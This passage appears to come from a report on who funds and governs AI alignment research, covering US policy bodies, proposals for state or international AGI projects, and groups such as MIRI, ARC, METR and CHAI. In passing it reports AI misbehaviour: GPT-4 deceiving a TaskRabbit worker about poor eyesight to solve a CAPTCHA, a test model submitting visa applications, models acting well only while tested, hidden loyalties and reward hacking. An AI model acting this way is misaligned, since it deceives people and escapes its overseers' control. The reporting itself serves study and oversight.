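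NIST plans to use the increase to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, study Chinese systems, and promote American AI abroad, so more money would not necessarily mean more alignment research. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, similarly gave officials 30 days to find federal grant money for developers of AI that detects software vulnerabilities. This security work is useful, but companies and banks already have good reasons to pay for it.

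### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day of the order on "super intelligence", Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord comes closer to addressing alignment than anything in CAISI's instructions. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems operate as the designers intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The first promise nearly matches the definition of alignment that Guest and colleagues use, but it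 leaves open whether the designers intended the right thing.

On 3 December the administration met the signatories and set deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas". By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

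These are specific enough for outsiders to notice a missed deadline, which is an improvement on the September text. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalties. Trump has called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. On the day of the signing, however, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

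The accord also leaves CAISI's role unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. CAISI could, for example, check the auditors by retesting a sample of the models they had approved, but nothing announced so far gives it that job.

### The Super Intelligence Force

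On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

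The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The period would end around 12 February 2027, or 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last of these could include alignment.

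Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, jailbreaks and similar incidents. The leaders told companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. But no new laws or rules came up at the meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

The Force may have more to contribute on the choice of values. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Companies usually involve a narrower range of people when deciding how their models should behave. But consultation confers legitimacy only if the people consulted can influence the result, and the administration has not explained how they would.

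By early December the Force had produced a charter, a request for a report, and the December timetable. The Justice Department had also set up its own task force to work with the Force, mainly on crime and foreign misuse (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026), but none of this work is alignment research.

### Closer to the president

CAISI has been moving towards the White House. According to The Information, as relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly in about April, and by October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under them. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White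 House office.

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Supporters also argue that a body near the president gets more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since a finding that a new model is dangerous is more useful if it reaches someone who can call the company's chief executive the same day. UK AISI was also promised more money after it moved closer to the prime minister, although no source connects the two.

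The American evidence is weaker. The White House approved the request for $28 million, but it had done so by June, months before the planned transfer. Since Kratsios and Cairncross were invited to help run the centre, it has lost a director and largely stopped publishing. They may not be responsible for either, but the public can see little benefit so far from CAISI's closeness to power.

Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. A CAISI report that one of the six companies had broken its promises would also embarrass Trump, who put his name to the accord and has asked the companies to police themselves.

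Political control could also work against a company. Suppose CAISI reported that Anthropic's newest model was unsafe and a competitor's was fine. After the dispute with the Pentagon and the removal of Burns, many people would suspect a political motive, even if the tests were sound and nobody had altered the results. The centre could lose credibility as a result.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks that framing model safety as national security favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This framing affects which alignment failures get studied, because intelligence agencies have more reason to care about a model that helps a foreign hacker than about one that manipulates its users.

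### What a law would change

Because no statute sets out CAISI's form, an administration can easily rename, move or shrink it. House Science Committee Republicans' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would set out that form in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text is a draft dated 16 June 2026 that leaves the sponsor and bill number blank, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it.

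The draft would place the centre in NIST and authorise $20 million a year, which is twice its present budget but less than the administration requested. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which would help it compete with companies for staff. Its director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, so CAISI could contribute to White House policy without moving its staff there. The draft also includes standards for reliability and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), so a sympathetic director could support some work relevant to alignment.

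The bill would have prevented little of what happened in 2026. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a first director within three months of its passage, but the bill sets no deadline for replacing a director who leaves and gives directors no fixed term or protection against dismissal. Burns's tenure could still have ended after four days. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to, and a director who can be dismissed at any time probably won't publish something the White House wants kept quiet.

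The draft would also bar the centre from publishing any information a developer had supplied, unless the developer consented. It is debatable whether this covers CAISI's own test results, because the centre produces them but the company provides the access. A cautious lawyer would probably ask for consent. CAISI doesn't need a company's cooperation to test a model that anyone can download, and many of the leading Chinese models can be downloaded. So the centre would find it easier to publish unfavourable results about Chinese models than about American ones.

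No government could use the information a company supplies to regulate that company, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. These limits might encourage companies to cooperate, but they would also allow a developer to release a model despite a worrying evaluation. The law would expire after five years, which is short for a body meant to keep up with a problem that may never be fully solved.

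Stronger protection would require a fixed term for the director, dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, and a duty to publish a summary of every evaluation by a set date, leaving out dangerous details. The courts might not accept the limits on dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and it is uncertain how far Congress can protect a more junior official. The courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish, because it leaves the president free to choose who runs the centre.

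## Proposals for a state-run or international alignment project

The British and American institutes depend on companies for the models they test. Some writers want governments to end this dependence by taking over frontier development, either nationally or through an international laboratory. Others would leave development to companies and have governments pay for alignment methods that every developer can use. No government has carried out any of these plans in full, so a funder has little evidence of how well they would work.

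### A national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for a national project, though Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't advocate one. She imagines that the US government has taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous.

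The US government could start with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. If it used the act to claim most of the advanced computing hardware, nobody else could train a frontier model, and it wouldn't have to nationalise any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that people disagree about whether the law allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

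Taxpayers would fund the project and the government would control the models. A board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, would approve or reject the training of new models. Staff would report on a model's dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever it showed an ability on a predetermined list. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The alignment researchers would work in separate teams, one for each approach, because nobody knows which approach will succeed.

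The reports would go to the board, to named officials in the executive branch, and to the project's own auditors and risk monitors. Outsiders would learn of a failure only if one of these people told them. Adoption would be simple because the project would be the only remaining developer.

Politicians have shown more interest in partial public ownership of AI companies. In mid-2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). Dolan reported in *Automatic for the people?* that President Trump was also open to public stakes. Kalash (2026) suggests in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that small non-voting stakes would be enough to give the public a share of the gains.

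A non-voting government stake in an AI company would change nothing about alignment research. A stake with a blocking vote could do more, but the government would also profit from the products it was supposed to restrain. Dolan notes that the US government's $10 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel grew to $50 billion in less than a year. A finance ministry with a similar stake in OpenAI would have reason to dislike a long delay for safety testing.

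### An international laboratory

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. The Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI", according to the 2026 essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Their goals differ and include creating a public alternative to commercial laboratories, setting up an institute that tests models, building frontier models jointly, and securing computing power for Europe. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage defines the term himself and leaves even the project's basic goals open.

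The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published the most complete proposal, *Building CERN for AI*, in early 2025. It puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The EU, member countries and private partners would pay most of it, and the laboratory would earn some income from licences and renting out computing power. European states and partners such as Canada would keep final control through a board of their representatives, and two expert boards would advise them.

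Open networks of universities and companies would do the less sensitive research. Sensitive work, such as cybersecurity research that could also help attackers, would stay with in-house teams with very little outside contact. Companies would not have to adopt the results, so the laboratory would need to persuade them through partnerships and licences.

CFG would reserve at least 25% of spending on staff and computing for foundational research, including interpretability and systems with mathematical limits on what they can do. If that share applied to the whole budget, it would be at least €2.5 billion a year, more than six times Fox's estimate of what the world spends on alignment. But not all of this research would be about alignment, and the other three quarters could go to building models, applications and hardware.

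European governments have launched something much smaller. On 2 December 2026 seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, announced a non-profit laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that its first phase should have over €1 billion in resources. Private partners have promised €800 million of that over five years, in money, computing and engineering help. The countries are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. Private developers were already building clusters of more than 100,000 chips when CFG published its blueprint.

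A public consortium would own the laboratory. Its founders favour open science but also hope for spin-off companies, and they haven't decided on the licences for publishing results or models. The planned subjects include models of the physical world, simulation and tools for scientific research, but not alignment. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new European laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies, in which case it would do little to improve access to frontier models.

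A treaty could stop anyone outside an international project from training frontier AI. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes moving all frontier training into one international facility, under an inspection agency backed by restrictions on chip imports. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, is far more detailed and includes a draft treaty, but Forethought calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

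Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would invest in exchange for shares and ban frontier training outside the project. Companies such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind would do the work under contract, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that no single country could take the system and leave.

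The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, including whether to release model weights and which values to align the system to, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a proposed set of values, but would need support from other founders to adopt one.

### Shared methods

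*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that states will soon run their own AGI projects. It proposes that they publish the code, training procedures and tests that make systems more aligned, but keep secret whatever makes them more capable. For example, if the United States found a better way to detect deceptive answers, it would release the method. This would make a Chinese system less likely to escape control, and the United States would keep its lead in capability.

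Under the essay's proposal, states and companies would keep control of their own models, and an independent authority would decide what counts as an alignment method. Before deploying a system, a developer would need safety results that outsiders could reproduce. Developers would also have to disclose alignment failures, but nobody would have to use a published method. The proposal relies on the fact that no government wants to lose control of its own AI. The essay contains no budget, but each state would presumably pay for the methods it developed.

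Funding outside research is much cheaper than building a laboratory, and it fits the public-good argument for state funding. The UK's Alignment Project already does this on a small scale. The difficulty is that safety and capability are entangled, as Blomquist and colleagues describe. The essay acknowledges that human feedback training improves both, and suggests publishing mixed methods without the capability details, even if that makes them harder to reproduce. This contradicts its claim that sharing alignment methods "costs nothing strategically". A government could sensibly start with interpretability tools and monitoring systems, where safety is easier to separate from capability.

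Inspection is another weak point. According to the essay, nuclear powers accept verification by their adversaries. The United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles under bilateral treaties, but the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only the facilities they choose to offer to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An AI project is also easier to hide than a missile silo.

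### Can a single project afford to wait?

The main argument for a single public project is that, without competitors, it could wait until its models are safe. Competing developers cut safety work because one that stops to check its model may fall behind one that doesn't.

Suppose an American company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer (these numbers are invented). It can spend one month on extra safety work before its rival catches up. If the government merges the American companies into one project, that project can spend eight months. If China responds by merging its own developers and closes the gap to three months, the American project still has two more months than the company had alone. The merger gains no time for safety work if Chinese spies steal the model weights.

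Competition puts pressure on safety, and the head of Anthropic has called for a slower pace. But competition can also improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. A government could also regulate the competitors instead of merging them, so the fair comparison is between a single project and several regulated ones.

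The claim that a public project would have no rival is harder to defend, because a national project would still be racing other states. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who created an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, wants an advantage "so steep, so insurmountable that no adversary or competitor can scale it", according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). Officials who had won funding by promising to race would find it hard to ask for a six-month pause.

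Forethought's 2024 note makes the same point about politics and adds that a merger might not increase the American lead. Pooling computing power would speed up the project, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might also accelerate its own AI work, try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

Even a project with extra time may not use that time for safety. Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules are meant to deal with this, but they depend on insiders who recognise a danger and leaders who listen. If the project is secret, few outsiders would have the expertise or access to contradict them. CAISI largely stopped publishing as it moved closer to the White House, and it only tests models. A secret project could also build a system with a hidden loyalty to the project's leaders. According to Forethought's 2024 note,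 this loyalty might go undetected if there are fewer independent experts.

Military aims could also take priority. Early in 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company, according to a Fortune report that SoylentNews reposted. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on its technology, and Hastings-Woodhouse identifies the same law as a route to a national project. The threat is a bad sign, though one dispute doesn't prove that a national project would neglect safety.

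Civilian priorities can also take precedence over alignment. In July 2026, American agencies committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which pays for 278 projects that use AI to speed up research, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The government can evidently find large sums for AI when it wants to, but it chose to spend this money on using AI for science.

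Forethought's 2024 note concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The group's 2026 design is more favourable to a single project, but only if several governments can restrain one another. It also tries to deal with rivals outside the project by offering shares and cheap access to countries that stop frontier training.

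The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for a treaty that includes China and weakest for a purely American project, which would be much easier to set up. Even a treaty might not last long. The 2026 design borrows from Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium for communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the same decade that its permanent agreements took effect, and was a private company by 2001.

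### What the Manhattan Project and CERN had

The leaders of the Manhattan Project agreed on its goal, a working atomic bomb, although most of the workers didn't know what they were helping to build. The project's scientists tested whether they had reached that goal in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. The government also started the work and understood the science behind it, whereas private companies developed frontier AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* considers this difference decisive. A government taking over AI today would have to learn the technology from the people who had been developing it.

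CERN's goals are more open-ended. CFG argues that CERN's founders offered an aspiration without promising a particular result, and that an AI laboratory needs the same freedom. That's fair, but physicists agree in advance how strong the evidence must be before they claim a discovery. When CERN announced in 2012 that it had found a particle consistent with the Higgs boson, the collaborations had met that standard. In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral prefers the Human Genome Project as a comparison. Its progress was even simpler to measure, because its scientists could count how much of the genome they had sequenced.

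Unlike a project to build a bomb, an alignment project has no agreed goal or measure of success. Jha and colleagues found three ideals behind the word "alignment", and a project could make systems reliable and still fail to prevent a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus even on how difficult the problem is, and quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. She proposes tracking how hard it is to stop deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the task properly. These are reasonable indicators, but a model, unlike a bomb, can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

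A public laboratory could still work on parts of alignment that have a clear test. For example, one team could train a hidden goal into a model, and the laboratory could count how often a second team finds it. Governments could fund many such projects without first agreeing on what a fully aligned system would be. They would find it much harder to decide when a single national project was finished, and its leaders would be making that decision under pressure to deploy.

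*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the bottleneck is enforcement and political will. It calls instead for an international treaty with red lines, followed by an inspection body like the IAEA. This would help where developers ignore alignment methods that already work. But inspectors would also need a reliable way to tell an aligned model from one that is pretending to be aligned, which nobody has yet developed.

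### Whose values a public project would serve

Supporters of public control also argue that governments have a better right to choose a system's values. Kalash writes that AI companies face a legitimacy crisis because nobody elected their executives, yet they want people to trust them with systems that may shape courts, schools and the media. The boards of charitable foundations are also unelected, whereas voters can remove an elected government and courts can overrule it.

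Sanders bases his claim partly on ownership, since companies trained their models on books, songs and code that generations of people produced. Reason, a libertarian magazine, replies that influence doesn't create ownership, and that living in a world full of past inventions doesn't give a senator a veto over Anthropic. This is a fairly good argument against taking the shares but a much weaker one against legislation, because a parliament doesn't need to own an airline to set safety rules for it.

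An elected government also has a mandate only from its own country's voters, while people all over the world use the same few models. This gap would be much more serious if the first project to build AGI became a de facto world government, which Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests is possible. The treaty design only partly closes the gap, because its nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought concedes that the arrangement would be unjust to most people, but defends the small membership as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

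An elected government can still write its own politics into a model. The Trump administration, for example, asked CAISI to look for propaganda only in Chinese models. An elected government has a better claim than a company or a donor to set limits on AI systems if it publishes those limits, courts can review them and the next government can change them. A secret national project would meet none of these conditions, even in a democracy.

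The argument doesn't support authoritarian governments, because their citizens can't vote them out. Better alignment could even make these governments more dangerous, which is the bad principal problem on an international scale. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* observes that dictators have always needed human enforcers, who have families and moral limits, and that AI could replace these enforcers. It presents shared methods as protection against this, but a published method for making a system obey its operator would be just as useful to a dictator.

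A project that excluded China would give it a reason to race, but including China would give an unelected government a say over values. Forethought's proposed treaty would encourage China to join as a non-founding member, which could buy shares and vote but could not outvote the United States. It isn't obvious why China would accept that. Sharing alignment methods would avoid this negotiation, because a country can use a published technique without giving anyone else a vote on its values, but the governments people have most reason to fear could use it too.

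## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other small donor-funded groups

Private donors were paying for alignment research long before governments took an interest in it. The oldest group they supported is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024). It spent several years building a community of people worried about the risks of AI, and made mathematical research its main focus in 2013.

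### The mathematics of agents

MIRI called this research "agent foundations". Textbook models of an agent usually treat it as separate from its surroundings, like a chess player looking down at a board. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may have to reason about itself. MIRI's mathematicians wanted to know what good reasoning would look like under those conditions.

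In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, calls the goal of its research "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI's researchers didn't expect their answers to be instructions for building an aligned system. Soares thought researchers were still confused about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics.

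The programme's best-known result, logical induction, concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly put the chance that it is a 7 at 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires anyone certain of the basic facts of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including the digits of pi.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) got round this by treating beliefs as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents 10% confidence that the statement is true. A slow theorem prover works through proofs in the background, while traders, which are simple computer programs, buy and sell shares at these prices. The reasoner passes the test if no trader that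 runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The test rules out, for example, a market that charges 20 cents for a share that pays a dollar if a given digit of pi is a 7, and does so for every digit too distant to calculate. A trader could sell one share for each digit. About one share in ten would pay out, so the trader would earn an average of 10 cents a share, and its profits would grow without limit. A reasoner that passes the test must therefore move its price towards 10 cents. The same argument applies to any other pattern that a fast program can spot.

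Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run a reasoning algorithm that traders can't exploit. Their shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists these two properties among twelve that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have only these two, and the other ten followed. One of the ten is that the reasoner trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, which would matter for a system that has to predict what it will conclude later.

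It is an elegant piece of mathematics, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on the subject. But the algorithm wastes computing power, can take an extremely long time to reach sensible prices, and doesn't make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves described it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares conceded that people who build machine-learning systems don't use it, but said they were never meant to.

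### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme alongside its mathematical research, to find a different foundation for AI that people could understand from the start. Nearly all modern AI learns by gradient descent, which reduces a model's errors in many small steps, and MIRI's leaders believed that systems built this way would be too opaque to align. In 2018 they announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them.

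MIRI's main worry was that an insight into how minds pursue goals might also help people build more capable AI. Its researchers reported that they had been holding back from whole lines of thought for this reason, and that they thought more freely once they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares also doubted that half-finished ideas would be much use to outsiders, and writing them up took time. He expected this secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less criticism from other scientists, and have less to show donors.

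MIRI's secrecy went much further than the selective sharing that Guest and colleagues later suggested, because it covered almost everything, before MIRI knew which findings were dangerous.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the second programme had "largely failed". Soares used the phrase to mean that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the programme to make it their main work. He could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support.

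MIRI was honest to announce the failure, when many institutions would have let the programme end quietly. But it had published so little of the work that outsiders could not find out which of Soares's three explanations was right, or learn enough to avoid repeating the failed research. Donors had a similar problem. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter was still asking which past failures had been justifiable and what they implied about the team's competence.

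### From research to advocacy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and did not find a technical one. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, a change it announced in January 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that its staff had become "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time". They now put more hope in an international agreement to halt frontier development for a very long time.

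Bourgon gives two reasons for the timing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was more impressive than some of his colleagues had expected, so less time seemed to remain. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended in 2023, the majority leader began by asking the guests for their estimates of the chance of doomsday.

One staff member dissented in the same announcement, saying they thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the long run, and that technical evidence aimed at scientific advisers and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in discouraging people from technical work.

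According to MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, its spending on research fell from $3.25 million in 2024 to $1.76 million in 2025, while its spending on outreach rose from $1.76 million to $3.80 million. Alignment probably received less than the research figure suggests, since *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) counts most of the institute's policy studies as research in its budget for 2026 and mentions only a "small amount" of technical alignment work. The institute's largest project of 2025 was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

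MIRI therefore no longer tries to lead alignment research, but it has shown an advantage of independence. A company would be unlikely to publish a book calling for an end to its own business, and a government institute that needs companies' permission to test their models would be reluctant to call for an end to theirs.

### Testing other people's models: ARC and METR

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its first major report was about how to get a model to reveal the information it has. Christiano and his colleagues imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the video still looks fine to the owner. The system may have detected the theft, but training that rewards answers people approve of could teach it to describe what the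 owner would believe from the video. ARC offered prizes for solutions and then turned to theoretical work on explaining a neural network's behaviour mathematically.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, praises Christiano but is sceptical of this approach, which it describes as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brained math proofs". Most progress in deep learning had come from experiments and crude tricks, and the essay predicts the same for alignment.

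It is much more enthusiastic about ARC's other project. A team led by Beth Barnes began testing whether language models could survive without human help, for example by copying themselves to new computers and earning money to pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic let the team examine GPT-4 and Claude before release. In one test, with some help from a researcher, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. The team found that the model could not yet survive on its own, but they had not tested the final version and could not train the model further to see what else it might do.

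In late 2023 the team became a separate non-profit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). It is best known for its "time horizon" measure, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR has relied on donations instead of fees from the companies whose models it tests, although it has accepted free access and computing credits from them.

Developers took up these ideas quickly. ARC's evaluators, a group of a few dozen people, proposed that a company should say in advance which dangerous abilities would oblige it to add safeguards or stop. Anthropic consulted the evaluators and adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions. The proposal changed, at least on paper, how some of the world's richest companies made decisions about release.

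But evaluations are a form of oversight. As *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out, they gain time but are not a direct attempt to solve the technical problem. ARC's theory of neural networks is such an attempt, but it has not been adopted on a similar scale.

### A university centre at Berkeley

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided most of the initial money with a grant of about $5.5 million. CHAI published in ordinary academic venues and trained doctoral students, which MIRI mostly did not.

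Russell's central idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from their behaviour. CHAI's researchers used a simple mathematical game to show why this might make the machine accept being switched off. Suppose a machine believes a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits, and a user who knows whether the plan is good switches it off only when the plan is bad, the average rises to 6, so the machine has a reason to leave its off switch working.

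That reason depends on the machine's doubt about its plan and on the user's judgement. A machine that is sure its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. In the example, the advantage of waiting also disappears if the user chooses wrongly two times in five. Ryan Carey later showed that a machine might have no incentive to obey if its model of human preferences is mistaken, which is the case one would worry about.

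Companies haven't generally built their chatbots as players in Russell's game. They train models on human preferences, but the method they use came from a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano. CHAI has had more influence through its people. Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley professors behind the off-switch result, went on to lead safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, and Adam Gleave, a former doctoral student at the centre, co-founded the non-profit FAR.AI.

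### Few donors, and an unwilling host

Small donors once mattered a good deal to MIRI. Soares (2015) announced that 263 people had given $631,957 in MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then, and MIRI (2018) raised $946,981 from 345 people three years later. Large funders soon overtook them. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million, more than two thirds of the support listed in MIRI's annual update.

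MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) shows a similar pattern. About 350 people gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, added $1.6 million, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The last three sources supplied 89% of the money. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, so much of MIRI's money in both 2020 and 2026 came from the same fortune.

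*2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* warned that the vitality of the field should not depend on one person, "even if that person is awesome". Four years later, many groups suddenly lost a large funder. The FTX Future Fund, set up in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September. On 10 November, as the exchange collapsed, the fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

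Groups that had already received FTX grants also risked losing the money, since a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes reclaim its gifts. ARC decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Disappointed applicants turned to Open Philanthropy, which paused most new commitments in the area while it reconsidered its standards. FTX's collapse therefore made money scarcer even for groups that had never applied to it.

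Savings offer some protection when donations fall. In 2024 MIRI received less than $600,000 in contributions and grants but spent $6.5 million, according to its accounts, drawing on generous donations from 2020 and 2021. It tries to hold two years of spending in reserve, which would give it time to replace a donor but would not fund a decade of research.

Having several funders helps less than it seems to if all the groups share the same ones. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters, and both have supported MIRI.

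Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 for a different reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the alignment problem to a wide audience. The institute still had willing donors, and Open Philanthropy had awarded it about £13 million in 2018. According to the institute, in 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, stopped it from raising money and hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

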